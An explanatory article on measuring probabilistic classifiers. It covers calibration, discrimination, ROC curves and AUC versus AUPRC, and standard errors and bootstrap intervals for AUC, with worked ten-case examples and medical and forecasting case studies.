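# Calibration and discrimination: measuring how well classifiers predict

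## Probability predictions, held-out data and two questions about them

Calibration and discrimination are two properties of a model that predicts probabilities. Discrimination is the extent to which the model gives higher probabilities to cases where the predicted event happens than to cases where it doesn't. Calibration is how closely the probabilities match how often the event happens. For example, if a model is well calibrated, the event happens in about 30% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 0.3. Weather forecasters and medical statisticians have long reported both properties, under various names, because a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

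A classifier takes a description of a case, such as a patient's age and blood results or the words of an email, and predicts the case's class. An ordinary classifier outputs only the class, while a probabilistic classifier outputs a probability for every class, and these add up to 1. With two classes, event and non-event, a single probability is enough. Most of the theory deals with two-class problems.

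### From a probability to a yes or no

Someone who has to act on a prediction usually needs a yes or a no, and gets one by choosing a threshold and treating every case at or above it as a yes. The right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is, although many people use 0.5 without thinking about it. Suppose a false positive has a loss of *A* and a false negative has a loss of *B*. For a case with probability *p*, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*A* for a yes and *pB* for a no, so yes is the better answer when *p* exceeds *A*/(*A* + *B*). *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which false positives are four times as harmful as false negatives, which puts the threshold at 0.8.

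In medicine, missing a disease is usually worse than a false alarm. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, discuss ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Clinicians often use a threshold of 10% to choose advanced over conservative surgery, which means accepting up to nine advanced operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries give acceptable thresholds ranging from 5% to 40%, which is a good reason for the model to output the probability and leave the threshold to them. But choosing a threshold this way assumes that the probabilities are right. If 30% of the women given a probability of 10% in fact have cancer, a 10% threshold is no longer the point where the expected harms of the two errors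 balance.

### Why evaluation needs held-out data

A flexible classifier can fit the noise in its data along with the patterns, so measuring it on the same data overstates how well it predicts. In *Using Logistic Model Calibration to Assess the Quality of Probability Predictions*, Harrell and Lee show how large the overstatement can be. They fitted a logistic regression (a standard model that converts a weighted sum of inputs into a probability) to data from 110 patients with non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, 50 of whom had responded completely to treatment. An automatic procedure chose the model's variables from 25 candidates. On a separate sample of 116 patients, the model scored worse than predicting the overall response rate for everyone. A second model, for which they condensed the 25 variables before fitting, scored slightly better than that constant prediction. Harrell and Lee say such overfitting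 usually makes predictions too extreme, such as 0.1 when the prediction should have been 0.25, or 0.9 when it should have been about 0.75.

Evaluation therefore needs held-out data, meaning labelled cases that played no part in fitting or tuning the classifier. The simplest way to get them is a train-test split. The analyst sets aside a random portion of the cases, perhaps a fifth, fits the classifier on the rest and computes every measure on the held-out portion. This is easy to explain and to do correctly, but it leaves fewer cases for fitting, and when the test portion is small the result depends considerably on which cases are in it.

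Cross-validation holds back less data from fitting. The analyst divides the data into, say, ten parts and fits the classifier ten times, each time leaving out a different part and predicting the cases in it. Every case then has a prediction from a model fitted without it. But these predictions come from ten slightly different models, so the result describes the fitting procedure more than any one classifier that a hospital might install.

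Both methods draw their test cases from the same population as the training cases. External validation draws them from a different place, period or setting, which is closer to how classifiers are used in practice. ADNEX's developers used data from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. The external validation in Van Calster and colleagues' case study included 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour.

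Test data can also stop being held out even when no classifier is refitted. A researcher who tries fifty classifiers on one test set and reports the best result has used the test set for tuning, and that result will be partly due to luck.

### The outcome and the true probability

Held-out data include outcomes, coded 1 for an event and 0 for a non-event, but not the true probabilities that the classifier estimates. The true probability is the chance of the event given the classifier's inputs, or P(*Y* = 1 | *X* = *x*) for outcome *Y* and inputs *X*. It depends on which inputs the classifier uses. Two patients with identical records have the same true probability even if one has an undetected infection, and adding a blood test to the record can change the true probability even though the patient has not changed.

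*Risk Predictions*, a course text, describes a spinner whose red sector represents the event. Before the needle spins, the forecaster estimates how much of the dial is red. Afterwards, people can see where the needle stopped but never how much of the dial was red.

A single outcome is therefore weak evidence about a single prediction. In a passage that Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce, the UK Met Office explained to the public that an 80% forecast of rain is not wrong just because a garden stays dry. It should be judged over many days with the same forecast, about 80% of which should be rainy. Harrell and Lee point out that predictions of a continuous quantity such as blood pressure are easier to check, since an analyst can plot predicted against observed values and read off the errors. With a binary outcome, even a perfect prediction of 0.2 differs from the outcome by 0.2 four times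 in five and by 0.8 otherwise.

Most evaluation compares predictions with outcomes and relies on large numbers of cases to average out the noise. *Evaluating Probability Forecasts* (Lai, Gross and Shen, 2011) proposed loss functions that compare the prediction with the event's actual probability instead. Researchers would prefer to make this comparison, but on real data they have to estimate it. They can compute it directly only in a simulation, where they set the probabilities and then draw the outcomes.

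### Ten cases, and what accuracy hides

The example for each measure uses the same ten invented cases, few enough to calculate by hand. A classifier gives four cases a probability of 0.2, two a probability of 0.5 and four a probability of 0.9. The event happens in five of the ten, so the base rate (the share of cases in which it happens) is 0.5.

| Prediction | Cases | Outcomes | Events | Share of events |
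|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 3 | 0.75 |
| All | 10 | | 5 | 0.50 |

The most familiar measure of a classifier is accuracy, the share of cases in which the yes-or-no prediction matches the outcome. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier predicts yes for six cases, four of which are events, and no for the other four, three of which are non-events, so its accuracy is 7 out of 10.

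Lowering every 0.9 to 0.51 and raising every 0.2 to 0.49 leaves accuracy at 7 out of 10, even though eight fairly confident predictions have become close to 0.5, like the rest. Changing the original predictions for the six cases at or above the threshold, so that the two non-events get 0.9 and the four events get 0.5, puts those six in exactly the wrong order but also leaves accuracy unchanged. Accuracy depends only on which side of the threshold each case falls, so it ignores the size of the probabilities and the order of the cases within each side.

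Accuracy also weights all errors equally. If a missed event does nine times the harm of a false alarm, as the 10% threshold for ADNEX implies, a threshold of 0.5 in the original table produces one missed event and two false alarms, for a total harm of 11 (9 + 2). A threshold of 0.1 classifies all ten cases as events, which produces five false alarms and a total harm of 5. The lower threshold leads to much better decisions even though it reduces accuracy from 0.7 to 0.5.

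Rare events make the problem worse. In 1884 J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of 2,803 yes-or-no tornado forecasts, of which 96.6% were correct (Murphy, 1996, *The Finley Affair*). Within two months the geologist G. K. Gilbert replied that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time. Gilbert was right about the measure, but Finley could tell dangerous days from safe ones to a considerable degree, which accuracy did not reflect. A tornado followed 28 of his 100 forecasts of one, but only 23 of his 2,703 forecasts of none, or less than 1%.

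Two questions recover information that accuracy discards. The first is whether cases in which the event happens get higher probabilities than cases in which it does not, which is called discrimination. Its usual measure, the AUC, depends only on the order of the predictions. The second is whether the probabilities match the frequencies, so that close to 20 of every 100 cases at 0.2 are events. This is called calibration, and calibration error measures the average size of the mismatch. Steyerberg, Vickers and colleagues (2010) asked the same two questions about patients and their risks in *Assessing the performance of prediction models*, and concluded that reporting discrimination and calibration will always be important for a prediction model.

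In the ten cases, the share of events rises with the prediction, from 0.25 to 0.50 to 0.75, so the classifier discriminates. Its calibration looks imperfect, because the cases at 0.2 produced slightly too many events and those at 0.9 too few, but chance could explain these differences. If each of the four cases at 0.9 had a true probability of 0.9, three or fewer events would still occur about 34% of the time. Judging a classifier takes far more than ten cases, though ten are enough to show how to compute a measure.

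Predictions can do well on one question and fail the other. Dividing all ten predictions by ten keeps their order but makes the probabilities far too low. Predicting 0.5 for all ten cases matches the observed frequency exactly but no longer ranks the cases.

### Where the two terms came from

Forecasters compared their probabilities with observed frequencies well before anyone had a theory of how to do so. Silva Filho and colleagues reprint a table that Cleve Hallenbeck published in 1920, which groups 123 rain forecasts by stated probability. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, and after 7 of the 31 between 20% and 29%.

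The modern literature starts with Brier's three-page article, *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a score that a forecaster could not improve by hedging, and proposed the mean squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, now called the Brier score. Brier also grouped 85 rain forecasts by predicted probability and compared them with what happened. The observed frequency of rain rose steadily from 7% in the lowest group to 50% in the highest, where the forecasts lay between 80% and 100%. In present-day terms, the forecaster discriminated but was badly overconfident. Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust the scale, but warned that a good match between forecast and frequency does not show how useful the forecasts are, because usefulness also depends on how often the forecaster predicts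 probabilities near 0% or 100%.

Meteorologists then found that Brier's score could be split into parts that measure the two qualities separately. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, credits Frederick Sanders with the first split, in 1963. Allan Murphy's *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) introduced the version that most people now use. Its three terms measure the uncertainty of the events themselves, "reliability" (calibration) and "resolution". The word "resolution" has caused confusion ever since, because Sanders had used it for a quantity that is small for good forecasters and Murphy used it for one that is large. Yates notes that both quantities reflect the same skill, distinguishing occasions when the event will happen from occasions when it will not. Yates, a psychologist, also suspected that research on human judgment was focusing on calibration at the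 expense of more important things.

Statisticians took up the subject at about the same time. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid described a forecaster as well calibrated if, for example, events assigned a probability of 30% occur 30% of the time in the long run. In *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (1983), DeGroot and Fienberg asked how to compare two forecasters who both meet that standard. They observed that a forecaster who announces the base rate every day meets it but is useless to anyone who already knows the base rate. They called the missing quality refinement. Of two calibrated forecasters, A is at least as refined as B if one could produce B's predictions by adding random noise to A's in a way that keeps them calibrated. The constant forecaster is the least refined, and one who always says 0 or 1 and is always right is the most refined. Some pairs in between cannot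 be ranked, which is one reason DeGroot and Fienberg turned to scores that summarize a forecaster's performance in a single number.

Medical researchers came to these two questions through a different problem, whether a test is worth doing. In *Evaluating the yield of medical tests* (1982), Harrell, Califf and colleagues measured how much a treadmill exercise test added to the prognosis of patients with suspected coronary disease, and found that it added surprisingly little to basic clinical measurements. Harrell and Lee trace the c-index, which equals the AUC for a yes-or-no outcome, to that work. They also described the two questions in nearly their current form, as discrimination and reliability. In a later tutorial, *Multivariable prognostic models* (1996), Harrell, Lee and Daniel Mark warned that careless modelling is especially likely to produce inaccurate predictions for new subjects.

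Interest in calibration grew in machine learning from the late 1990s, again for a practical reason. The support vector machine, then a leading method, outputs a signed distance from a boundary rather than a probability. John Platt fitted a logistic curve to convert that distance into a probability. This was an early case of what the field now calls recalibration, which means changing a fitted classifier's output with a function learned on separate labelled data. In 2005 Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana tried Platt's curve on a wide range of classifiers. It worked well for those that were underconfident, with predictions bunched too near the middle. It fitted overconfident classifiers poorly, and Silva Filho and colleagues warn that applying it to them is likely to make their calibration worse.

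## Discrimination: ranking events above non-events

Discrimination is easy to check at a single threshold, but the result depends on the threshold. The ROC curve shows the results at every threshold, and the area under the curve (AUC) summarizes them in one number.

### The ROC curve

Two rates describe a classifier's yes-or-no predictions at a given threshold. The true positive rate, also called sensitivity or recall, is the share of events that get a yes. The false positive rate is the share of non-events that get a yes, or 1 minus the specificity. Lowering the threshold can only add yeses, so both rates rise or stay the same. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold falls from above the highest prediction to the lowest. The name comes from the radar engineers who developed the curve during the Second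 World War.

For the ten cases, the curve has four points.

| Threshold | Events with a yes | Non-events with a yes | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 | 1 |

The area under the three straight segments joining the points is 0.06 + 0.14 + 0.54 = 0.74. If every event had a higher prediction than every non-event, the curve would go straight up to the top left corner and the area would be 1. Predictions unrelated to the outcome produce a curve close to the diagonal and an area of about 0.5.

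### AUC as a share of pairs

The AUC has a second definition that needs no curve. Take every pair made up of one event and one non-event. Score the pair 1 if the event has the higher prediction, ½ if the two predictions are equal and 0 if the event has the lower one. The AUC is the average score:

AUC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) / (*n*₁ × *n*₀),

where *n*₁ is the number of events and *n*₀ the number of non-events.

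The ten cases contain 5 × 5 = 25 such pairs. Each of the three events at 0.9 outranks the three non-events at 0.2 and the one at 0.5, and ties with the one at 0.9, so it scores 4.5 points. The event at 0.5 scores 3.5 points. The event at 0.2 scores 1.5 points, all from ties. The total is 3 × 4.5 + 3.5 + 1.5 = 18.5, and 18.5/25 is 0.74, the same as the area.

So if someone draws one event and one non-event at random, the classifier has a 74% chance of ranking them correctly, with a coin toss to settle ties. Medical statisticians call this the c statistic, for concordance. Dividing the Mann–Whitney *U* statistic, a standard tool for comparing two groups, by the number of pairs gives the same value. Credit scorers often report 2 × AUC − 1, called the Gini coefficient, which is 0.48 here.

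Ties matter when a classifier gives only a few distinct predictions, as a small decision tree does. Seven of the 25 pairs are ties, so counting ties as failures would lower the AUC to 0.60 and counting them as successes would raise it to 0.88. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) note in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that ROC software normally uses either the average or the lower bound, so two programs can report different values for the same predictions.

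### What AUC depends on

Halving every prediction in the example turns 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 into 0.1, 0.25 and 0.45. All 25 pairs keep their order, so the AUC is still 0.74. But the average prediction drops from 0.54 to 0.27, although half the cases are events. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier now predicts no event for every case. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUC at 0.91, even though a doctor following the model would then advise against advanced surgery for a woman at extremely high risk. Any strictly increasing transformation of the predictions leaves the AUC unchanged. For that reason, *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) uses the ROC curve to assess only discrimination and a different plot to assess calibration.

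AUC does not depend on the base rate as such. If an analyst adds more non-events whose predictions are distributed like those of the existing ones, the share of correctly ordered pairs stays the same. It does depend on how much the cases differ from one another. Suppose the true probabilities in a population are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a classifier reports each one exactly. Events are then more common at high probabilities, with density 2*p*, and non-events at low ones, with density 2(1 − *p*). The share of non-events below *p* is 2*p* − *p*², so

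AUC = ∫ 2*p*(2*p* − *p*²) d*p* = 4/3 − 1/2 = 5/6,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. R-bloggers' *0.83 is a Special AUC* (2020) reaches the same figure by simulation. No classifier with the same inputs can rank the cases better than their true probabilities do, so 5/6 is a ceiling. The remaining sixth comes from chance, because some cases at 0.3 are events and some at 0.7 are not.

The ceiling falls as the population becomes more uniform. For a classifier that reports the true probabilities, a similar calculation gives

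AUC = ½ + *D* / (4π(1 − π)),

where π is the base rate and *D* is the average difference between the true probabilities of two randomly chosen cases. With true probabilities spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7, *D* is 0.133 and the best possible AUC is only 0.63. Spread evenly from 0 to 0.1, they allow an AUC of 0.675.

A model can therefore have a lower AUC when a hospital applies it to a narrower group of patients, such as those a family doctor has already referred, even if each probability is as accurate as before. This is a problem when comparing AUCs from different studies, such as 0.75 in one and 0.80 in another, but not when comparing two classifiers on the same cases. Van Calster and colleagues also reject any fixed AUC threshold for calling a model useful.

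### Rare events and the precision-recall curve

Many researchers think AUC makes classifiers look too good when events are rare. They are concerned about precision, the share of yes predictions that turn out to be events, which medical writers call positive predictive value. Saito and Rehmsmeier illustrate the problem with two sets of 20 cases. In the first set, 10 cases are events, and the classifier predicts yes for 6 of them and for 4 of the 10 non-events. In the second, 5 cases are events, and it predicts yes for 3 of them and for 6 of the 15 non-events. Sensitivity, specificity and accuracy are 0.6 in both sets, but precision drops from 0.6 to 0.33. Both sets would give the same point on a ROC plot. Saito and Rehmsmeier argue that when events are rare, people who see a good ROC curve tend to misread specificity and expect yes predictions to be more reliable than they are.

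They recommend the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at every threshold. The area under it is the AUPRC. Analysts often approximate it by average precision, which weights the precision at each threshold by the recall gained there. In the ten cases, precision is 3/4 at a threshold of 0.9, 4/6 at 0.5 and 5/10 at 0.2, so average precision is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.67 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.68. If each non-event appeared ten times, there would be 5 events among 55 cases. The AUC would still be 0.74, but average precision would fall to 0.19. Average precision for random predictions would also fall, from 0.5 to 0.09, because it equals the base rate.

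Replacing AUC with AUPRC takes a longer argument than this arithmetic. It runs roughly as follows:

1. When events are rare, a classifier can combine a high AUC with low precision.
2. People who use the classifier care about precision.
3. A high AUC is therefore misleading.
4. Researchers should therefore compare classifiers by AUPRC.

A classifier with a high AUC can have low precision. If 10 of 1,000 people have a disease, a test that catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest produces 99 false alarms, so only one in twelve positive results is correct. Low precision matters a great deal if every positive result leads to an expensive laboratory experiment, and less if it leads to a cheap second test for a deadly disease.

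Van Calster and colleagues see "no grounds to call AUROC misleading" when precision is low (AUROC is another abbreviation for AUC). AUC measures ranking, not precision, and does so equally well at any base rate. They add that an event's rarity does not determine how harmful errors are, so false alarms about a rare event need not be especially harmful. In their view, AUPRC mixes discrimination with the base rate, has no clear interpretation and leaves out the true negatives, which usually matter in medicine. They also object to the partial AUC, which counts only the part of the curve above some minimum sensitivity or specificity, because the acceptable minimum depends on the base rate and on the other rate.

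*The precision* (2015), an article in the *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology*, supports the opposite conclusion. It recommends AUPRC because, in data on a biomarker for rare diseases, AUPRC had a correlation of 0.995 with positive predictive value, against 0.724 for AUC. But AUPRC is an average of positive predictive values, so a correlation near 1 is expected and does not show that positive predictive value is the right thing to compare.

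The most detailed case against the final step comes from McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. They wrote both areas in a common form. Let *t* be the prediction for a randomly chosen event, FPR(*t*) the false positive rate at that threshold and *q*(*t*) the share of all cases with a prediction above *t*. Then

AUC = 1 − E[FPR(*t*)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) E[FPR(*t*) / *q*(*t*)].

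Apart from the base rate, the only difference is the division by *q*(*t*). Few cases lie above a high threshold, so *q*(*t*) is small there, and dividing by it gives more weight to false positives near the top of the ranking.

For example, six cases ranked from the highest prediction to the lowest might have the outcomes 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0. A non-event is directly above an event in two places, at positions 1 and 2 and at positions 4 and 5. Swapping either pair raises the AUC from 0.56 to 0.67. Average precision rises from 0.59 to 0.76 if the top pair is swapped, but only to 0.64 if the lower pair is. McDermott and colleagues proved that this pattern holds in general, and their result does not involve the base rate. The choice between AUC and average precision therefore depends on which ranking mistakes matter most.

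When a population includes groups with different base rates, a measure that favours the top of the ranking can favour the group with more events, because most of the high predictions will belong to that group. McDermott and colleagues proved that if a model is perfectly calibrated in one group and the base rate in that group approaches zero, the swap that improves AUPRC most is almost certainly within the other group. They then simulated two groups with base rates of 5% and 1% and repeatedly changed the ranking to improve either AUC or AUPRC. Choosing changes by AUC improved both groups together, while choosing them by AUPRC favoured the group with more events and, in one version of the experiment, made the ranking in the other group worse.

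Their evidence from real data is weaker. They trained models on four public data sets and compared groups defined by sex or race. Results were mixed where the groups had similar base rates, but AUPRC favoured the higher-rate group more clearly as the difference in base rates grew. The rank correlation between that difference and the degree of favouring was 0.905, though the base rates differed much less than in the simulation and the effects were mild. This supports caution about choosing a model by AUPRC when groups' base rates differ sharply, but doesn't show that every such choice is harmful.

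McDermott and colleagues still recommend AUPRC for some purposes, such as choosing a few candidate molecules for costly drug experiments, where only the highest-ranked candidates matter. They prefer AUC when nobody yet knows how the model will be used, and when missing an event is worse than a false alarm, as in early cancer screening. Screening of this kind uses a low threshold, so the mistakes that matter are among the low predictions, where AUPRC gives mistakes the least weight.

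They also searched more than 1.5 million papers for the claim that AUPRC is better for imbalanced data and found it in 424. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support and another 135 cited only papers that did not make the claim. The most frequently cited source argued that the precision-recall *curve* can be more informative, but did not argue for using the area under it. Distinguishing the curve from the area resolves much of the dispute. Saito and Rehmsmeier are right that a user should know the precision to expect, and a plot or table of precision at realistic thresholds shows this. AUPRC does not, because it averages precision over all thresholds, most of which nobody would use.

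### Hand's objection: costs that vary with the classifier

In 2009 the statistician David Hand raised a different criticism, which applies at any base rate. He argued that AUC is incoherent as a summary of how well a classifier would perform across many possible decisions. Researchers often use it this way because it covers all thresholds. Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, restate Hand's argument before replying to it.

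With a loss of *A* for a false positive and *B* for a false negative, as before, the best threshold is the score at which the actual share of events is *A*/(*A* + *B*), the cost proportion. For a calibrated classifier, that score equals the cost proportion. For other classifiers the relation is different, but each threshold is still best for exactly one cost proportion if the ROC curve is smooth and concave. An average over thresholds is therefore also an average over cost proportions.

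Hand then asked which average AUC represents. If *A* and *B* add up to 2, the expected loss with the best thresholds is

4π(1 − π)(1 − AUC),

provided that each threshold has a weight equal to how often the classifier gives that score. The population with evenly spread true probabilities confirms the formula. At a cost proportion of *c*, the false positive rate is (1 − *c*)², the false negative rate is *c*² and the loss is *c*(1 − *c*). Its average over all values of *c* is 1/6, which is exactly 1 − AUC.

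The AUC weighs missed events against false alarms differently for different classifiers. If a calibrated classifier mostly predicts around 0.5, its AUC mainly reflects decisions in which the two errors are about equally harmful. If it mostly predicts around 0.05, its AUC mainly reflects decisions in which a missed event is about 19 times as harmful as a false alarm. But the harm of missing a tumour depends on the tumour and the treatment, not on which classifier a hospital is testing. Hand compared using different weights for different classifiers to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres. Hand proposed replacing the AUC with the H-measure, which uses the same distribution of relative harms for every classifier, centred on equal harm.

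Flach and colleagues accept the derivation. They point out that it does not affect the interpretation of AUC as a share of correctly ordered pairs, which involves no costs. They also reject the premise that people always use the best threshold. A user may not know it, and the best threshold on one data set may not be the best on the next. So they calculated the expected loss for a different procedure, in which the threshold is the score of a randomly drawn case and all cost proportions are equally likely, whatever the threshold. The result is

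2π(1 − π)(1 − AUC) + (π² + (1 − π)²)/2.

This loss also decreases linearly as AUC increases, and the distribution of costs is now the same for every classifier. With equal numbers of events and non-events, the loss ranges from 1/4 for a perfect ranking to 3/4 for a completely reversed one.

The reply is mathematically sound but assumes a procedure that few people would knowingly use. The procedure sets thresholds without regard to how harmful each kind of error is, so even a perfect ranking has a loss of 1/4. A year later, the same three researchers, Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012), gave a better answer in *A Unified View of Performance Metrics*. They showed that AUC is also linearly related to expected loss when a user chooses what share of cases should get a yes and raises that share as missed events become more harmful. Screening programmes with a target for how many people to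 examine work in a similar way.

Their example compares a naive Bayes model (a simple classifier that treats its inputs as independent within each class) with a decision tree on one data set. The naive Bayes model had the higher AUC, 0.791 against 0.671, but the worse Brier score, 0.328 against 0.231. With all cost proportions equally likely, the expected losses were:

| How the user sets the threshold | Naive Bayes | Decision tree |
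|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| At the probability the costs imply | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| By rank, to give the share of yeses the costs imply | 0.188 | 0.248 |

The naive Bayes model had the lowest loss of all for a user who relied only on its ranking, but a user who took its probabilities at face value would have done better with the tree. AUC is informative about how useful a model's ranking is, but can be badly misleading about how useful its probabilities are.

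Flach and colleagues were also unconvinced by the H-measure. They showed that it is a variation on an existing measure, the area under the cost curve, and Hand had conceded that the H-measure's particular distribution of costs was arbitrary. In AUC's favor, Berrar (2014), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Ranking Measures With Respect to Robustness to Noise*, compared AUC, the H-measure and three other ranking measures on synthetic and real data, and found AUC the most robust to noise overall. This does not answer Hand's objection, though, since a robust measure can still average over the wrong costs. If the costs are known, calculating the loss directly is better than using either measure.

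### When a wrong ranking has the higher expected AUC

AUC has an odd property even as a pure measure of ranking. Byrne (2016) demonstrated it with four cases in *A note on the use of empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts*. There is a probability of 1/2 that only cases 1 and 2 are events, 7/16 that only case 3 is, and 1/16 that only case 4 is. The true probabilities of the four cases are therefore 1/2, 1/2, 7/16 and 1/16.

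A forecaster who ranks the cases in that order has an AUC of 1 if cases 1 and 2 are the events, 1/3 if case 3 is the only event, and 0 if case 4 is the only event. The expected AUC is 31/48. A forecaster who wrongly puts case 3 first has a higher expected AUC, 33/48, because AUC divides by the number of pairs of an event and a non-event, which varies with the number of events. Putting case 3 first lowers the AUC by 1/2 when cases 1 and 2 are the events and raises it by 2/3 when case 3 is the only event. The second outcome is slightly less likely, but the gain is large enough to raise the expected AUC.

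Byrne's other example is closer to practice. A forecaster has to rank 100 cases, 10 of which have some feature, and considers two models equally likely. Under one model, the event has a probability of 0.4 in cases with the feature and 0.5 in the rest. Under the other, these probabilities are 0.95 and 0.9. Averaging the models gives 0.675 with the feature and 0.7 without it, so the cases without the feature should rank higher. But that ranking has an expected AUC of 0.496, lower than the 0.504 expected from the reverse ranking.

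In both examples the outcomes depend on one another, through a shared cause or a shared uncertainty about which model is right. Byrne proved that the true ranking is always best if the outcomes are independent or if the number of events is fixed in advance. The problem does not arise for a fixed classifier and a random sample of unrelated patients. It could arise in a forecasting contest where one shock, such as a recession, affects every case, although Byrne had to choose rather extreme numbers to produce even a small reversal.

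### More than two classes

AUC compares two groups, so a problem with more than two classes requires combining several comparisons. The simplest method is to compute one AUC for each class against all the others and take the plain average, known as the macro average. The micro average instead pools every combination of case and class into a single two-class problem. In 2001, Hand and Robert Till proposed averaging the AUC over all pairs of classes.

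Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, give a small example with four cases and three labels, where a case can have more than one label. The AUCs for the three labels are 0.50, 1.00 and 0.67, so the macro average is 0.72, but the micro average is only 0.60. The micro average pools the scores for all labels, so it also compares the score of one label in one case with the score of a different label in another. These comparisons can go wrong even when a classifier ranks well within each label, because its scores for some labels may be generally too high or too low. Prati and Johari also show that the AUC for a single class does not change with how common the class is, provided that the distribution of predictions stays the same among cases in the class and among cases outside it. The micro average does change, because common classes contribute more to the pool.

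### How precise an AUC is

The precision of an AUC estimated from held-out data depends more on the number of events and non-events than on the number of pairs. A test set with 250 of each contains 62,500 pairs. If these were independent, an AUC of 0.8 would have a standard error of 0.0016. The actual standard error is larger because each case appears in 250 pairs, so one badly ranked event can put many pairs in the wrong order.

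James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published the best-known correction in 1982:

SE² = [AUC(1 − AUC) + (*n*₁ − 1)(*Q*₁ − AUC²) + (*n*₀ − 1)(*Q*₂ − AUC²)] / (*n*₁*n*₀).

*Q*₁ is the probability that two random events both outrank one random non-event, and *Q*₂ is the probability that one random event outranks two random non-events. For a particular family of score distributions, *Q*₁ = AUC/(2 − AUC) and *Q*₂ = 2AUC²/(1 + AUC), so an analyst can calculate the standard error from the AUC and the numbers of events and non-events.

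At an AUC of 0.8, *Q*₁ is 0.667 and *Q*₂ is 0.711. The results for 500 cases, and for a larger set with the same low base rate, are:

| Events | Non-events | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 250 | 0.020 | 0.76 to 0.84 |
| 50 | 450 | 0.039 | 0.72 to 0.88 |
| 189 | 1,701 | 0.020 | 0.76 to 0.84 |

With 10% events, the same precision requires nearly four times as many cases. For ADNEX, with 434 malignant and 460 benign tumours and an AUC of 0.91, the formula gives an interval of 0.89 to 0.93. Van Calster and colleagues published the same interval, which they obtained with the bootstrap.

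In 1988, Elizabeth DeLong and two colleagues described a method that makes no assumption about the distribution of scores. For each event, it calculates the share of non-events that the event outranks, and for each non-event, the share of events that outrank it. The variance of the AUC is the sample variance of the first set of shares divided by *n*₁, plus that of the second set divided by *n*₀. In the ten cases, the shares for the events are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, and the non-events happen to have the same five values. Each set has a variance of 0.068, so the standard error is √(0.068/5 + 0.068/5) = 0.165. Hanley and McNeil's formula also gives 0.165. The usual 95% interval extends from 0.42 to 1.06, above the largest possible AUC of 1, which shows that this approximation fails in very small samples.

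DeLong's method is especially useful for comparing two classifiers on the same cases. The same cases tend to be difficult for both, so the errors in their AUCs are correlated and partly cancel in the difference. If each AUC has a standard error of 0.020 and the correlation between them is 0.8, the difference has a standard error of about 0.013. Treating the two AUCs as independent would give 0.028, and an analyst who did so might dismiss a difference of 0.03 even though it is more than twice the correct standard error.

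The bootstrap estimates the uncertainty in the AUC by resampling instead of using a formula. The analyst draws a new sample of the same size from the test cases, with replacement, recalculates the AUC and repeats this a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the results form the percentile interval. To compare two classifiers, the analyst calculates both AUCs on each resample and records the difference. Researchers sometimes use more than one method as a check. For example, *Comparative Evaluation of Deep Learning-Based and WHO-Informed Approaches for Sperm Morphology Assessment* (2026) reports both DeLong and bootstrap intervals.

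In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026), André, Heitz and colleagues tested how well bootstrap intervals work in small samples. For each of 19 models on each of 12 medical image classification tasks, they fitted a smooth distribution to the model's outputs and treated it as the truth. They then drew thousands of artificial test sets from each distribution and counted how often the interval contained the true value. For AUC, a nominal 95% interval typically reached at least 92.5% coverage with about 25 cases.

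Such an interval is valid but very wide. Even with 1,000 cases, the typical interval for AUC was wider than 0.05. This agrees with Hanley and McNeil's formula, which requires about 1,200 cases, half of them events, for an interval of that width around an AUC of 0.8. Many published differences in AUC between classifiers are smaller than 0.05, so a modest test set often cannot show which of two classifiers ranks better unless the analysis accounts for both being tested on the same cases.

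André and colleagues found the percentile bootstrap the most dependable method across settings. A corrected version, BCa, had better coverage for AUC in small samples, while the "basic" bootstrap, which reflects the percentile interval around the estimate, was usually the worst. Macro averages over several classes needed more cases than micro averages for reliable coverage. When events are rare, a resample may contain none, and its AUC is then undefined. With 5 events among 100 cases, this happens in about 0.6% of resamples.

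All these intervals describe a fixed classifier on new cases from the same population, so they leave out the variation from refitting the classifier on different data. Analysts who have no separate test set and correct the AUC for overfitting must include that variation, and can choose from several bootstrap methods. *Estimand-specific bootstrap confidence intervals after optimism correction for prediction models* (2026) compares these methods in simulations with 1 to 40 events per candidate variable, and records how often each one produces an interval.

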